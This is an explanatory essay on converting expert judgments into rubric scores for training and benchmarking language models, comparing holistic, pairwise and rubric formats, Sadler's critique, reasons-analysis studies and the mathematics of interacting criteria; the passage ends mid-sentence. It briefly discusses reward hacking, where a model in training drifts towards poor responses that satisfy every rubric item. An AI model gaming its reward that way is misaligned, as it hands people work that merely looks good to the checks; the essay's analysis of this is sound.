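# What can be lost when expert judgments are split into rubric scores

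## How expert judgments are turned into training data

A language model learns much of its behaviour from scores. In the later stages of training, developers have the model respond to thousands of prompts, give each response a number called a reward, and adjust the model so that it writes more responses like the high-scoring ones. Researchers call this reinforcement learning. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, also rank models by score. In mathematics and programming, software can often produce the score by checking the answer against a known one or by running the code. There is no answer key for a legal memo or for advice to a company's board, so an expert has to read the response, and someone then has to reduce the expert's opinion to a number.

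Developers ask for the expert's opinion in one of three formats. The expert may give a response a single overall score or choose the better of two responses. Both are holistic judgments, meaning verdicts on a piece of work as a whole. In the third format, the expert uses a rubric, a list of criteria fixed before scoring. The expert gives a sub-score on each criterion, and a formula called an aggregation rule combines the sub-scores into one number. Rubrics come from schools. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that education researchers distinguish between making one judgment that applies all the criteria together and describing the work on each criterion separately. Some researchers think the separate scores lose part of what the expert knew, while others think they are more reliable and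 more useful than the overall verdict.

### One memo in three formats

For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts write questions from their own work experience and grade six models' answers. One question, used here to compare the formats, concerns a German grocery chain with 12 billion euros in revenue. Its board wants 20% more revenue and a higher profit margin within five years, without borrowing more than four times annual earnings. The chief executive can open 300 shops in northern Italy, form a joint venture with an Italian supermarket company, or invest mainly in the German shops and run a small Italian trial. The task was to write a one-page memo recommending one option. One model's memo recommended the German plan, gave reasons against the other two, and included a caveat that the plan would not automatically deliver the growth.

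To give an overall score, an expert reads a memo and rates it, say, 3 out of 5. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this format as a baseline for training. A model judge (a language model that scores model outputs) rated each response from 1 to 10, and the rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, became the reward. Overall scores are quick to give, but one rater's 3 may be another's 4, and the score doesn't include the rater's reasons.

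In a pairwise comparison, which education researchers call comparative judgment, the expert sees two memos and says which is better. Arnal's experts ranked all six models' memos, and a ranking of six contains fifteen such choices. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare unlabelled work by models and by humans in the same occupation. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The comparisons gave one model, Claude Opus 4.1, a win rate of 47.6%, which is the share of its work that the graders judged to be as good as the human's or better.

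A win rate is enough for a test. Training needs a number for each single response, and the usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as the most common basis for this step. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every response a number r such that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

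If the reward model gives two memos equal numbers, it predicts a 50% chance that the expert will prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring memo's chance to 73%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the preferred memo led by one point and 1.31 if it trailed by one. Only differences between the numbers matter, so experts don't have to decide what a 3 means. After training, the reward model can score memos that no expert has read. Comparisons also discard information. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some early projects asked raters how strongly they preferred one response on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to better or worse before training.

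A rubric splits the expert's judgment of the grocery memo into separate scores. Arnal's experts scored every memo from 1 to 5 on five attributes. One of them gave this memo 5 for knowledge of the domain, 2 for reasoning, 5 for actionability, 5 for communication and 4 for fit with the local market, an average of 4.2. Despite the high average, the same expert found that the memo met only two of the eight requirements that the question's writer had set for it.

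Task-specific lists of the second kind are now the usual rubrics for professional work. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals in law and finance, who wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks, with 10 to 30 criteria per task. Each criterion had to be a true-or-false statement about exactly one aspect of the response and could not repeat another criterion. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of spreadsheet work, has about 11 criteria per task.

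### The weighted sum

The usual aggregation rule is a weighted average. Each criterion j has a weight w_j for its importance and receives a sub-score s_j, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_k s_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k).

Dividing by the total weight keeps the result between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. In one of their training methods, Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfall" criteria, which a response meets by avoiding an error, had a weight of 0.9. The table applies these weights to two memos on the grocery question. Memo A resembles the real one. Memo B is imaginary and has many figures but no recommendation to the board. The first three criteria are shortened from the expert's checklist. The fourth criterion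 and the choice of labels were invented for this example.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an option and explains why it rejects the others (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives investment and earnings at the end of year five (important) | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Compares labour costs with and without entering Italy (optional) | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Proposes nothing that would break the debt limit (pitfall) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
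| Score | 2.9 in total | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

The memos tie, although the board asked for a recommendation and only one of them has it.

Developers use different rules to combine sub-scores, so the same sub-scores can produce different overall scores. Akyürek's experts could give undesirable properties weights as low as −10. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula that gives a response credit for each undesirable property it avoids. *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric scoring (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), instead subtracts a penalty for each undesirable property present, divides by the total positive weight and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If a rubric has one desirable property of weight 3 and one undesirable property of weight −1, an empty response, which has neither, scores 0.25 under the first formula and 0 under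 the second.

Gunjal and colleagues tried an intermediate method, in which a model judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. The criteria direct the judge's attention, but the judge makes an overall assessment rather than combining separate scores with an explicit formula.

### Why developers turned to rubrics

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that developers relied mostly on holistic judgments and preferences until about 2023. Rubrics spread quickly in 2025 and 2026, first in benchmarks and then in training, in large part because reinforcement learning had succeeded in mathematics and code, where a program could check the answers. Gunjal and colleagues point out that checking an answer amounts to using a rubric with a single criterion, "does this match the known answer?", and a weight of one. Adding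 criteria extends the same method to medical questions that have no answer key. They also criticize reward models trained on comparisons, which need a great many comparisons and tend to reward superficial features such as length and formatting.

Training also requires more evaluations than experts can provide. Gunjal's medical training set has about 20,000 prompts, and the model in training wrote 16 responses to each, which makes some 320,000 responses in one pass through the data. Arnal's experts needed around five hours to evaluate six very long responses. A model judge, however, can apply a finished rubric as often as necessary. Users of rubrics argue that they also make the judge's job easier. Malaquias et al. (2026) argue in *Prosa*, a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, that judging one criterion is a smaller task than giving an overall score, which requires a strong model to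 weigh many dimensions at once. Akyürek and colleagues tested how well judges do the smaller task. Their better model judges agreed with the experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.60 compared with 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Automation can go further and leave little expert input. Language models wrote the rubrics for Gunjal's main training sets, using reference answers in place of expert guidance.

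The remaining argument for separate scores is that they are easier to audit. Anyone can check a sub-score against the response. Rao and Callison-Burch add that separate scores show which criteria raters disagree about and which ones a system keeps failing. Akyürek and colleagues grouped their criteria by subject and found that, on a cluster about international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. A tally of votes between the two models would not have shown that Grok-4 was weak in that area. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) favour comparisons in *JudgmentBench*, a study of legal work, and think they may better preserve the tacit side of expertise, but they accept that rankings built from preferences are harder to audit.

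### What "independent" means

The case for rubrics relies on the idea that criteria can be independent. Chen and colleagues define a rubric as consisting of "mutually independent units". "Independent" can refer to at least three different properties, and a rubric can have one without the others.

Scoring criteria independently may mean that the rater scores each one in a separate step. Rao and Callison-Burch's software sends a separate request for each judge and criterion, so two judges and ten criteria require twenty requests. The aim is to limit the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores for individual criteria. Separate requests can only partly limit this effect, because each one still contains the whole response, and a polished style can influence every score. The effect is harder to avoid with human experts, who can't forget the score they gave for reasoning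 when they score communication.

Two criteria are statistically independent if knowing whether a response met one doesn't help predict whether it met the other. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, illustrate the problem with correlated criteria using two blood tests that both rise with inflammation. A doctor who treats the tests as separate evidence counts the inflammation twice. To avoid this in rubrics, the researchers measure how criteria correlate across many responses and adjust the weights so that a correlated group isn't counted several times.

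Experts' sub-scores are far from independent. In Arnal and colleagues' data, each attribute's correlation with the average of the other four lies between 0.63, for communication, and 0.82, for actionability. This could reflect a halo effect, or better models could be better at everything, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone. The correlations also depend on which responses are rated. In HelpSteer, an earlier set of rated responses, coherence correlated with overall helpfulness at 0.63. In its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), the same correlation was 0.50, and there stronger models had written the responses, most of which were coherent.

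Finally, criteria may be independent in the sense that their values add up, so that meeting one improves the verdict by the same amount whatever else the response does. The weighted sum assumes this. In the table, the year-five figures add 0.7/2.9, or 0.24, to any memo's score, but the board values them mainly when they support a recommendation. Two criteria interact when the effect of one on the holistic judgment depends on the level of the other. Some developers write particular interactions into the scoring rule. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that answer questions about images, a confirmed pitfall error cancels the credit for the answer and for all the positive criteria.

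The dispute over rubrics is mainly about this last property, which the other two do not guarantee. Different people could score the recommendation and the figures, and the two sub-scores could be uncorrelated across a thousand memos. The criteria would still interact, because the interaction comes from how an expert values the two together.

### Where information can go missing

Omission loss is information about the holistic judgment that the full set of sub-scores does not contain, so no formula applied to those scores can recover it. An expert might distrust the grocery memo because it relies on the existing shops growing by 2 to 3% every year, but no checklist item covers that assumption. Shen and colleagues list poor coverage among the common faults of rubrics. Akyürek's experts had instructions to cover every aspect of a perfect response, which amounts to asking for no omission loss.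 It is doubtful that an expert can do that in advance.

Aggregation loss is information in the sub-scores that the aggregation rule discards. Memos A and B have different sub-scores but the same total. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a starker example. Under equal weights, an answer that names the wrong capital of France beats the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. They propose better weights, which do help. Doubling the weight of the recommendation puts memo A ahead by 0.74 to 0.49. But memo B still gets nearly half the marks for figures that support no proposal, which a rule that includes interactions between criteria could prevent.

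Scoring error is noise or distortion that enters when a rater has to score each criterion. A second expert graded the same grocery memo and gave it 3, 1, 2, 2 and 1 on the attributes that the first had scored 5, 2, 5, 5 and 4. Their checklist scores were close, at one and a half items and two. Some of the gap in attribute scores may reflect real disagreement about the memo, and some may arise because the second expert is a harsher grader. Experts also disagree when they judge responses as a whole. Across EuroExec, two experts' direct rankings of the same responses had a rank correlation of 0.34, where 1 would mean identical order. The rankings implied by their attribute scores agreed about as weakly, at 0.35. In Patwardhan and colleagues' study, professionals who only had to say which piece of work was better agreed with one another 71% of the time.

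## Why experts may be unable to divide a judgment among preset criteria

University teachers argued about rubrics before AI developers did. In many fields they gave each essay one overall mark until the mid-1990s, when universities began to move towards separate marks on criteria that students receive in advance. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that the newer method gives many pieces of work the wrong grade. According to Sadler, rubric grades and overall grades would differ for many works even if graders never made a mistake.

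The argument applies to work with no single right answer, such as essays, field reports, designs and clinical consultations. Sadler excludes tasks whose criteria cover everything quality could mean. For example, when students devise a procedure for solving a class of problems, a grader can test whether it works, how long it takes and how it handles hard cases, and may have nothing left to judge. Some programming tasks for language models fit this exception. The grocery memo doesn't, because two good memos could recommend different options for different reasons.

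### How graders use a rubric in practice

Sadler's evidence consists of observations about how academics mark, which Sadler checked in conversations with colleagues. The paper has no counts, so the observations show that certain problems occur but not how often.

Graders usually form an overall opinion of an essay while noticing particular strengths and faults, then fill in the sub-scores. They rarely reread the essay for each criterion. Some decide on the total first and distribute points among the criteria to match it, a habit that researchers on school writing described as early as 1963. Sub-scores produced this way contain little information beyond the overall impression, which may be one reason the attribute scores in EuroExec correlate so strongly.

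Experienced graders also notice that an essay can seem brilliant without being outstanding on every criterion, and that another can do well on every criterion and still seem mediocre. Averaging the scores makes such mismatches hard to avoid. On five attributes, a memo with scores of 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3 averages 4.2, as does one with 5, 4, 4, 4 and 4, even though the first might contain the best idea anyone has had about the company and the second might be merely competent. Only a memo with a 5 on every attribute can get the top score.

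According to Sadler, when graders' overall verdict differs from the total of their sub-scores, they usually trust the verdict and adjust the sub-scores to match. They seldom mention this to students or colleagues, because it looks like fudging. This weakens the claim that rubrics are easy to audit, because the adjusted sub-scores justify a verdict the expert had already reached.

Sometimes, while reading a student's work, the grader can identify a crucial criterion that isn't in the rubric. University rules don't let the grader count it, because the published list works as a contract with the students. Sadler thinks such cases are bound to happen, because every list is a sample of the possible criteria. Published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, whereas a collection Sadler assembled from such lists had more than 50 and was still incomplete.

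I think AI developers can answer much of Sadler's complaint by revising the rubric. They have no contract with the model they are training, so they can add the new criterion and have a model judge rescore every earlier response. Their rubrics also have less to cover, since each one in PRBench is for a single task, whereas a university rubric may serve for every essay in a course. But somebody has to keep reading whole responses to notice what the rubric lacks, because a model in training writes different responses each month.

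Criteria can also overlap in ways no one foresees. "Coherence" and "structure" seem distinct in a rubric, but after scoring the first few criteria, a grader may find that they have already accounted for everything of note in the essay. Sadler explains that the meaning of such words depends partly on the work being graded. Developers respond by writing narrower criteria that overlap less, as in PRBench. But Sadler expects finer division to make the judgment harder to put back together, because it removes the relations between the parts.

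Teachers use different lists of criteria for the same kind of work, and few ask whether the choice of list changes the grade. It can change it a lot. One EuroExec expert rated the grocery memo highly on general attributes but found that it failed most of the task-specific checklist. Graders also often agree on the total but disagree about the parts. Sadler points out that addition alone can produce this pattern, so it doesn't necessarily show that they share a sense of overall quality. With six yes-or-no criteria of equal weight, only one combination gives a total of 6 but 20 give a total of 3, so two graders can both award 3 without ticking any of the same criteria.

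### The formula and the question of the true grade

Sadler also questions adding up criterion scores. A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on any other. Graders may not think that way. If an essay barely addresses the question, its polished presentation is irrelevant, and giving it marks for polish misleads the student. Decision researchers have also described conjunctive rules, which require a minimum level on every criterion, and disjunctive rules, which award the grade for a high enough level on just one. Sadler suspects that graders use a mixture of these rules without knowing it, and perhaps different rules for different grades.

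Adding up scores also misses interactions between criteria. Six criteria have 15 possible pairs and 42 larger combinations, and any of them could matter to a particular verdict. Developers don't need to model every combination to improve on a plain sum, so Sadler may be too pessimistic in doubting that a more elaborate formula would be practical. *V-Rubrics*, for example, handles one important interaction with a one-line rule that cancels all positive credit after a confirmed serious error.

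All of this assumes that the overall verdict is right and the rubric grade is wrong. Sadler admits that no independent test of a grade exists, but argues that the overall verdict is truer because it can take in any criterion and any combination of them. This argument is weak, because the same freedom lets irrelevant things influence the grade. Sadler's own list of failings includes tiredness, drifting standards, prejudice, what the grader knows of the student's character, and the effect of the previous few essays on the next one. Sadler adds that the smaller judgments in a rubric probably suffer from many of the same faults, and concludes only that holistic grading deserves another look.

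A rubric by itself may not make graders consistent, although supporters of rubrics say it does. In *How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment*, Sievers (2023) predicted that a rubric would produce the most agreement because people apply their own standards unevenly from one work to the next, while a fixed list and weighting hold everyone to the same procedure. Sievers had 135 first-year psychology students assess short essays with a rubric, with a single overall score, or by comparing pairs. Agreement was low to moderate with the rubric and with overall scores, and high with comparisons. The advantage of comparisons is uncertain because they needed a different statistic, and the results may not apply to experts because the raters were first-year students.

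### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Revision works only for criteria that somebody can name. According to Sadler, some qualities have no name yet and take a paragraph or a metaphor to describe. Others may be impossible to express at all, and Sadler connects these to what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. People acquire such knowledge through experience and pass it on by working together, so a written list can't contain it. A retail executive might read the grocery memo and feel sure that the shop managers would never carry out the plan, without being able to point to the sentence that caused the doubt.

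The executive may be right, but the feeling may also come from habit or from a surface cue such as an unfamiliar layout, and it would probably feel the same either way. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. Sometimes people don't even know that something influenced them.

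This finding can support arguments for and against rubrics. An expert who writes a rubric may list criteria that sound plausible instead of those that actually drive the expert's verdicts, and may choose the weights just as poorly. But an expert who can't identify the causes of a judgment can't rule out bad causes either. When the outcome eventually becomes known, as when a patient recovers or a loan defaults, researchers can check unexplained verdicts against it. Experts' overall judgments have a mixed record in such checks. The grocery chain memos are unlikely to get a check like this, because it would require running the chain twice.

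Tacit knowledge is a reason to use pairwise comparisons, since an expert can choose the better memo without explaining the choice. It is a weaker reason to replace rubrics with written explanations. In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) propose doing so for judgments of fiction. After giving up on a large tree of criteria, they had one person question an expert in conversation and trained a model on about 100 of the resulting explanations. They accept that putting tacit knowledge into words always loses some of it. They also leave out judgments like "this sentence doesn't read right", which are nearly pure tacit knowledge, because a model can learn little from them.

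Training made the researchers' model better at separating good from bad choices in 20 pairs of literary options, as measured from the probabilities it assigned. The p-value was 0.041 at the best of seven checkpoints. This is weak evidence because the researchers chose that checkpoint by its result. They also didn't train a model on rubric scores for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show which format loses more.

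### When a list leaves out part of what it claims to measure

A test can leave out part of the quality, or construct, that it is meant to measure. Samuel Messick, a psychologist who worked on the validity of tests, called this construct underrepresentation. A driving test with no night driving would be an example. Zou and Xu apply the idea to rubrics and conclude that any finite list of criteria is in principle incomplete, because creative work can succeed in ways that nobody anticipated.

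Omission loss is what the sub-scores miss of the expert's verdict, while Messick's construct underrepresentation is what a test misses of the quality it is meant to measure. If an expert marks memos down for bullet points, a rubric that leaves out bullet points loses information about the verdict but may measure the memos' quality better. Messick called the opposite fault construct-irrelevant variance, the part of a score that comes from something the test was not supposed to measure. Holistic judgments are exposed to it because nothing limits what the expert can consider.

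"In principle" also covers gaps that do little harm, such as a missing criterion that changes one verdict in a thousand. Sadler suggests testing how serious the gaps are by looking for work that is plainly outstanding but doesn't excel on all the criteria, and for work that is strong on all of them but isn't good. If a determined search finds neither, the list is sufficient. Universities don't usually have time for this. Reinforcement learning carries out the second search even if developers don't intend it, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, including poor responses that satisfy every item. A gap that rarely mattered in students' essays could therefore matter much more when the rubric is used as a reward.

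### Whether giving reasons changes the judgment

Besides leaving things out, a rubric might change the expert's opinion. Scoring the criteria would then damage even an overall verdict that the expert gives afterwards. The best-known evidence comes from a study in which people rated strawberry jams.

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste and rate five jams that experts had already rated, chosen from across the quality range. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. Ratings from the students who wrote about their studies correlated with the experts' at 0.55. For those who gave reasons for liking or disliking the jams, the correlation was 0.11, close to no relationship. Wilson and Schooler argue that people who look for reasons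 settle on features that are easy to mention, then base their ratings on those features even if these had mattered little before.

The second experiment, in which 243 students chose among college courses, is closer to a rubric. Some students analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Rating every attribute seems to have harmed choices in a different way from analysing reasons. Most courses have some good and some bad features, and students who rated them all ended up with more moderate opinions and distinguished less between the courses.

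It's not clear how much we can learn about rubrics from these results. According to Game Developer, a trade magazine, the jam experts rated the jams on 16 separate characteristics rather than relying on a gut reaction. So the study found that untrained people's unexamined liking matched a trained panel's item-by-item assessment, which supports rubrics nearly as much as it supports intuition. In the course experiment, the students rated the attributes and then made their own choice. Nobody combined their ratings with a formula, so we don't know whether a weighted sum of those ratings would have agreed with the experts better or worse than the students' choices did.

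In *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, published in The MIT Press Reader, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks raise other doubts about the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before they explained any of their reactions, so they may have forgotten or confused the tastes. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts', but five people are far too few to settle the question. Taste is also unusually hard for untrained people to describe. Wilson and Schooler themselves concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making".

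Students may also have no reason to agree with experts about jam. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) avoided this problem by using people's own later opinions as the standard. Forty-three students looked at five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous, and some gave reasons for their opinions before picking one to take home. Of the 21 students who had not given reasons, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About 25 days later, the researchers telephoned to ask whether the students had kept and hung the poster, how much they liked it and what price they would sell it for. On a standardised scale, the students who had given reasons averaged 0.26 below the mean and the others 0.26 above it.

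A poster only has to please its owner. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* (2020) uses the poster experiment as an example of a case where the first reaction is already a good guide, so thinking longer can only lead away from it. First reactions seem a much worse guide to whether a business plan would break a debt limit.

Expertise probably matters even more. Wilson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who knew little about politics changed their political views after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people gave reasons that fitted what they already thought and kept their views. If the same holds for lawyers and executives, asking them for reasons would change their verdicts little. Their stated reasons might still not be the real ones, since people who know a subject well can also find better justifications.

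There seems to be no preregistered direct replication of either of the 1991 experiments. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little*, used the choice of college courses again to study the mechanism, but they changed the procedure. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel present the jam study as a classroom exercise with correlations of nearly 0.60 and under 0.20, but they give no sample size, so it adds little evidence. Some psychologists had reported a related effect, that people choose better among complex options after a distraction than after conscious thought. According to The MIT Press Reader, a study of almost 400 people found no such advantage under any of the conditions it tried. That result is a reason to be careful with small studies in this area, though it doesn't refute Wilson and Schooler, who compared giving reasons with not giving them.

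### Which faults belong to the list and which to any list

The list of criteria is at fault if graders can name a missing criterion after reading the work, or if two criteria turn out to mean the same thing. Developers can correct both faults, and for a familiar kind of task they should run out of large corrections fairly soon. However much they correct the list, it can still fail on a response unlike any they have seen, because experts who finish it before reading can only cover what they were able to imagine. I expect such responses to be more common in fiction or strategy than in tax advice.

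No written list of criteria can fully capture tacit ones. How much is lost depends on whether the listed criteria rise and fall with the unlisted one. If plans that shop managers would reject also tend to have vague timetables, a criterion about timetables recovers part of what the executive sensed. Adding "overall quality" to the list is a simple way around the limit, but Sadler objects that this counts the other criteria twice. Putting all the weight on that item removes the double counting, but then the expert is giving a holistic score and no longer using a rubric.

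A list of criteria can in principle preserve an expert's judgment, however strongly the criteria interact. Six yes-or-no criteria produce 64 possible patterns, and an expert could in principle give a verdict on each. If the six covered everything relevant and the expert scored them correctly, that table of verdicts would lose nothing. Zou and Xu hold that scoring any preset list item by item destroys the judgment, even a list of three. Interaction alone can't support a claim that strong. They would also need to show that experts cannot score the items properly one at a time. Their evidence for this is their annotators' experience that a verdict such as "this paragraph does not work as a whole" belonged under no single item.

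If the effect of giving reasons occurs in experts, any list they fill in before giving a verdict would produce it, whatever the criteria. Developers can avoid most of it by collecting the overall verdict before the sub-scores. The list then can't affect the verdict, although the verdict will influence the sub-scores.

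## The mathematics of joint judgments and separate scores

Zou and Xu argue mathematically that scoring a list item by item destroys the judgment. They hold that a rubric assumes its criteria are conditionally independent, so it replaces the joint probability P(x | y₁, …, yₙ) with the product P(x | y₁) × … × P(x | yₙ). The assumption is false for a story, because character shapes plot and plot limits tone.

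The notation comes from a theory of literary quality in Zou and Xu's *Calibrated Surprise* (2026). In that theory, x is a writing choice, such as what a character does next, and each y is a constraint on that choice from character, plot, diction or theme. Rubric scores don't appear in the formula. To apply it to rubrics, let x be the expert's verdict on a memo and yᵢ the sub-score on criterion i. P(x | y₁, …, yₙ) is the probability of that verdict given all the sub-scores, and P(x | yᵢ) is its probability given only the sub-score on criterion i.

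### The product formula

Sub-scores are conditionally independent given the verdict if, among memos with the same verdict, knowing one sub-score doesn't help predict another. Bayes' rule says that

P(x | y₁, …, yₙ) = P(x) · P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) / P(y₁, …, yₙ).

Under conditional independence, P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) splits into P(y₁ | x) × … × P(yₙ | x). A second use of Bayes' rule turns each factor P(yᵢ | x) into P(x | yᵢ) · P(yᵢ) / P(x). This puts P(x) in the denominator n times, and one of these cancels with the P(x) at the front. Terms without x are the same for every verdict, so

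P(x | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ P(x)^(1−n) · P(x | y₁) × … × P(x | yₙ),

where ∝ means equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities of all the verdicts add up to 1. The bare product lacks the term P(x)^(1−n). It counts the base rate of the verdict n times instead of once, so it is wrong even when the criteria are conditionally independent.

The error can be large. Suppose 10% of memos are good, and that good memos meet each of two criteria 90% of the time while bad memos meet each 10% of the time. Out of 100 memos, 9 good ones and 9 bad ones meet the first criterion, so a memo that meets it has a 50% chance of being good, and the same is true of the second. For a memo that meets both, the bare product is 0.5 × 0.5 for "good" and 0.5 × 0.5 for "bad", which again gives a 50% chance. The corrected formula divides the first product by 0.1 and the second by 0.9, which gives 2.5 against 0.28, or a 90%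 chance that the memo is good. This matches a direct count, since 81 good memos and 9 bad ones out of 1,000 meet both criteria. The bare product gives the right answer only when every verdict is equally common.

Image-generation researchers use the corrected version. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) derives it for images that must show several concepts at once. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) also writes out the constant, reports that image models violate conditional independence in practice, and adds a training penalty to enforce it. According to a theorem in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025), the corrected product combines the conditions correctly if each one changes only its own part of the image.

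Rubrics, however, don't multiply probabilities. They add up sub-scores, and a sum relies on a different assumption. The two are connected through logarithms. If the verdict is either good or bad, taking logarithms of the corrected formula gives

log odds of "good" = log odds at the base rate + a contribution from y₁ + … + a contribution from yₙ.

In the example, each criterion a memo meets multiplies the odds that it is good by nine, and each one it misses divides them by nine. So conditional independence between yes-or-no criteria is one way to justify a weighted sum, because some weighted sum will then rank memos correctly by their chance of being good.

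A weighted sum can reproduce an expert's verdict even when the criteria are dependent given that verdict. Suppose the verdict is how many of two criteria, A and B, a memo meets. A sum with equal weights reproduces it exactly. Yet among memos with a verdict of 1, those that meet A all fail B, so the criteria are completely dependent once the verdict is known. The weighted sum does assume additivity, meaning that the values of the criteria add up.

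Zou and Xu make this better argument in *QUIET* (2026), a benchmark of story writing. They object that rubrics assume quality is a weighted sum and so discard every interaction between criteria. That is true of a plain weighted sum, but it is an objection to the formula, not to scoring the criteria separately. They also limit the objection to creative work and accept that rubrics have clear advantages of scale for highly standardized tasks.

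### What averages hide and sub-scores keep

Zou and Xu compare the weakness of rubrics to the basic statistical fact that marginal distributions don't determine a joint distribution. A marginal distribution describes how often memos meet one criterion, and the joint distribution describes how often each combination of criteria occurs. Suppose two models each write 100 memos on the grocery question.

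| Model 1 | Gives the figures | No figures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an option | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| No recommendation | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

| Model 2 | Gives the figures | No figures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an option | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| No recommendation | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Both models meet each criterion half the time, so the totals in the margins are identical and the average rubric score is 0.5 whatever the weights. If the board can only use a memo that has both a recommendation and figures, Model 2 produces 50 usable memos and Model 1 produces 25. A leaderboard of pass rates by criterion can't show this difference.

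But a file of rubric scores contains more than the marginals. The rater scores every criterion on the same memo, so each row records a combination of scores, and anyone can fill in the two tables by counting rows. Developers would lose the joint distribution if they had one batch of memos scored for recommendations and another for figures, or if they kept only the averages. Even each memo's total preserves part of the joint distribution, since Model 2's memos all have totals of 0 or 2, while half of Model 1's have a total of 1. The fact that marginals don't determine the joint distribution is therefore a good reason to publish the scores for each response, but not to stop collecting sub-scores.

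### Matching wine to food

Information theory can measure how much a sub-score reveals about a verdict. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If an expert calls a proportion p of the work good, the uncertainty, or entropy, of the verdict V is

H(V) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The mutual information I(V; A) is how much learning the sub-score on A reduces this uncertainty on average. In the examples below, A and B are yes-or-no criteria, and each piece of work has a 50% chance of meeting each one, independently of the other, so all four combinations are equally likely.

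In the worst case for separate scores, the work is good only when A equals B. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the theory of decisions with several criteria, gives the example that most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Let A be "the main course is beef" (otherwise it is fish) and B be "the wine is red" (otherwise it is white). If all four pairings are equally common, half the meals are good, so the verdict has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing only that the wine is red, or only that it is white, leaves a 50% chance that the meal is good, so B carries 0 bits of information about the verdict. The same is true of A, but A and B together carry the full bit. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses the opposite case, an outcome that occurs only when A and B differ, as the standard example of information that exists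 only in a combination.

No weighted sum ranks the four meals correctly. Their scores are 0 for fish with white wine, w_A for beef with white, w_B for fish with red, and w_A + w_B for beef with red. The two good meals have the same total score as the two bad ones, w_A + w_B, so no choice of weights can place both good meals above both bad ones. The best linear fit predicts 0.5 for every meal and explains none of the variation.

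Bouyssou and Pirlot report a common reply from decision analysts, who say that such failures almost always come from badly chosen criteria. Replacing the two criteria with "the wine suits the food" removes the interaction. Similarly, a rubric writer could replace the poor criteria "recommends Italy" and "the figures favour Italy" in the grocery memo with "the recommendation follows from the figures". This only works if the writer knows about the interaction beforehand. It also puts a small holistic judgment back into the rubric, because the rater has to consider the recommendation and the figures together.

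### When a memo needs both criteria

A less extreme case is probably more common. Suppose the board needs both a recommendation (A) and figures (B), and a memo with only one of them is useless. A quarter of the memos are good, so the entropy of the verdict is 0.811 bits. Half the memos fail A, which settles the verdict. The other half pass A and have an even chance of being good, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the verdict. On average 0.5 bits remain after learning A, so A carries 0.311 bits. B also carries 0.311 bits by itself, and the pair carries all 0.811.

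The two separate amounts add up to only 0.623 bits. The chain rule of mutual information, which Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, accounts for the total:

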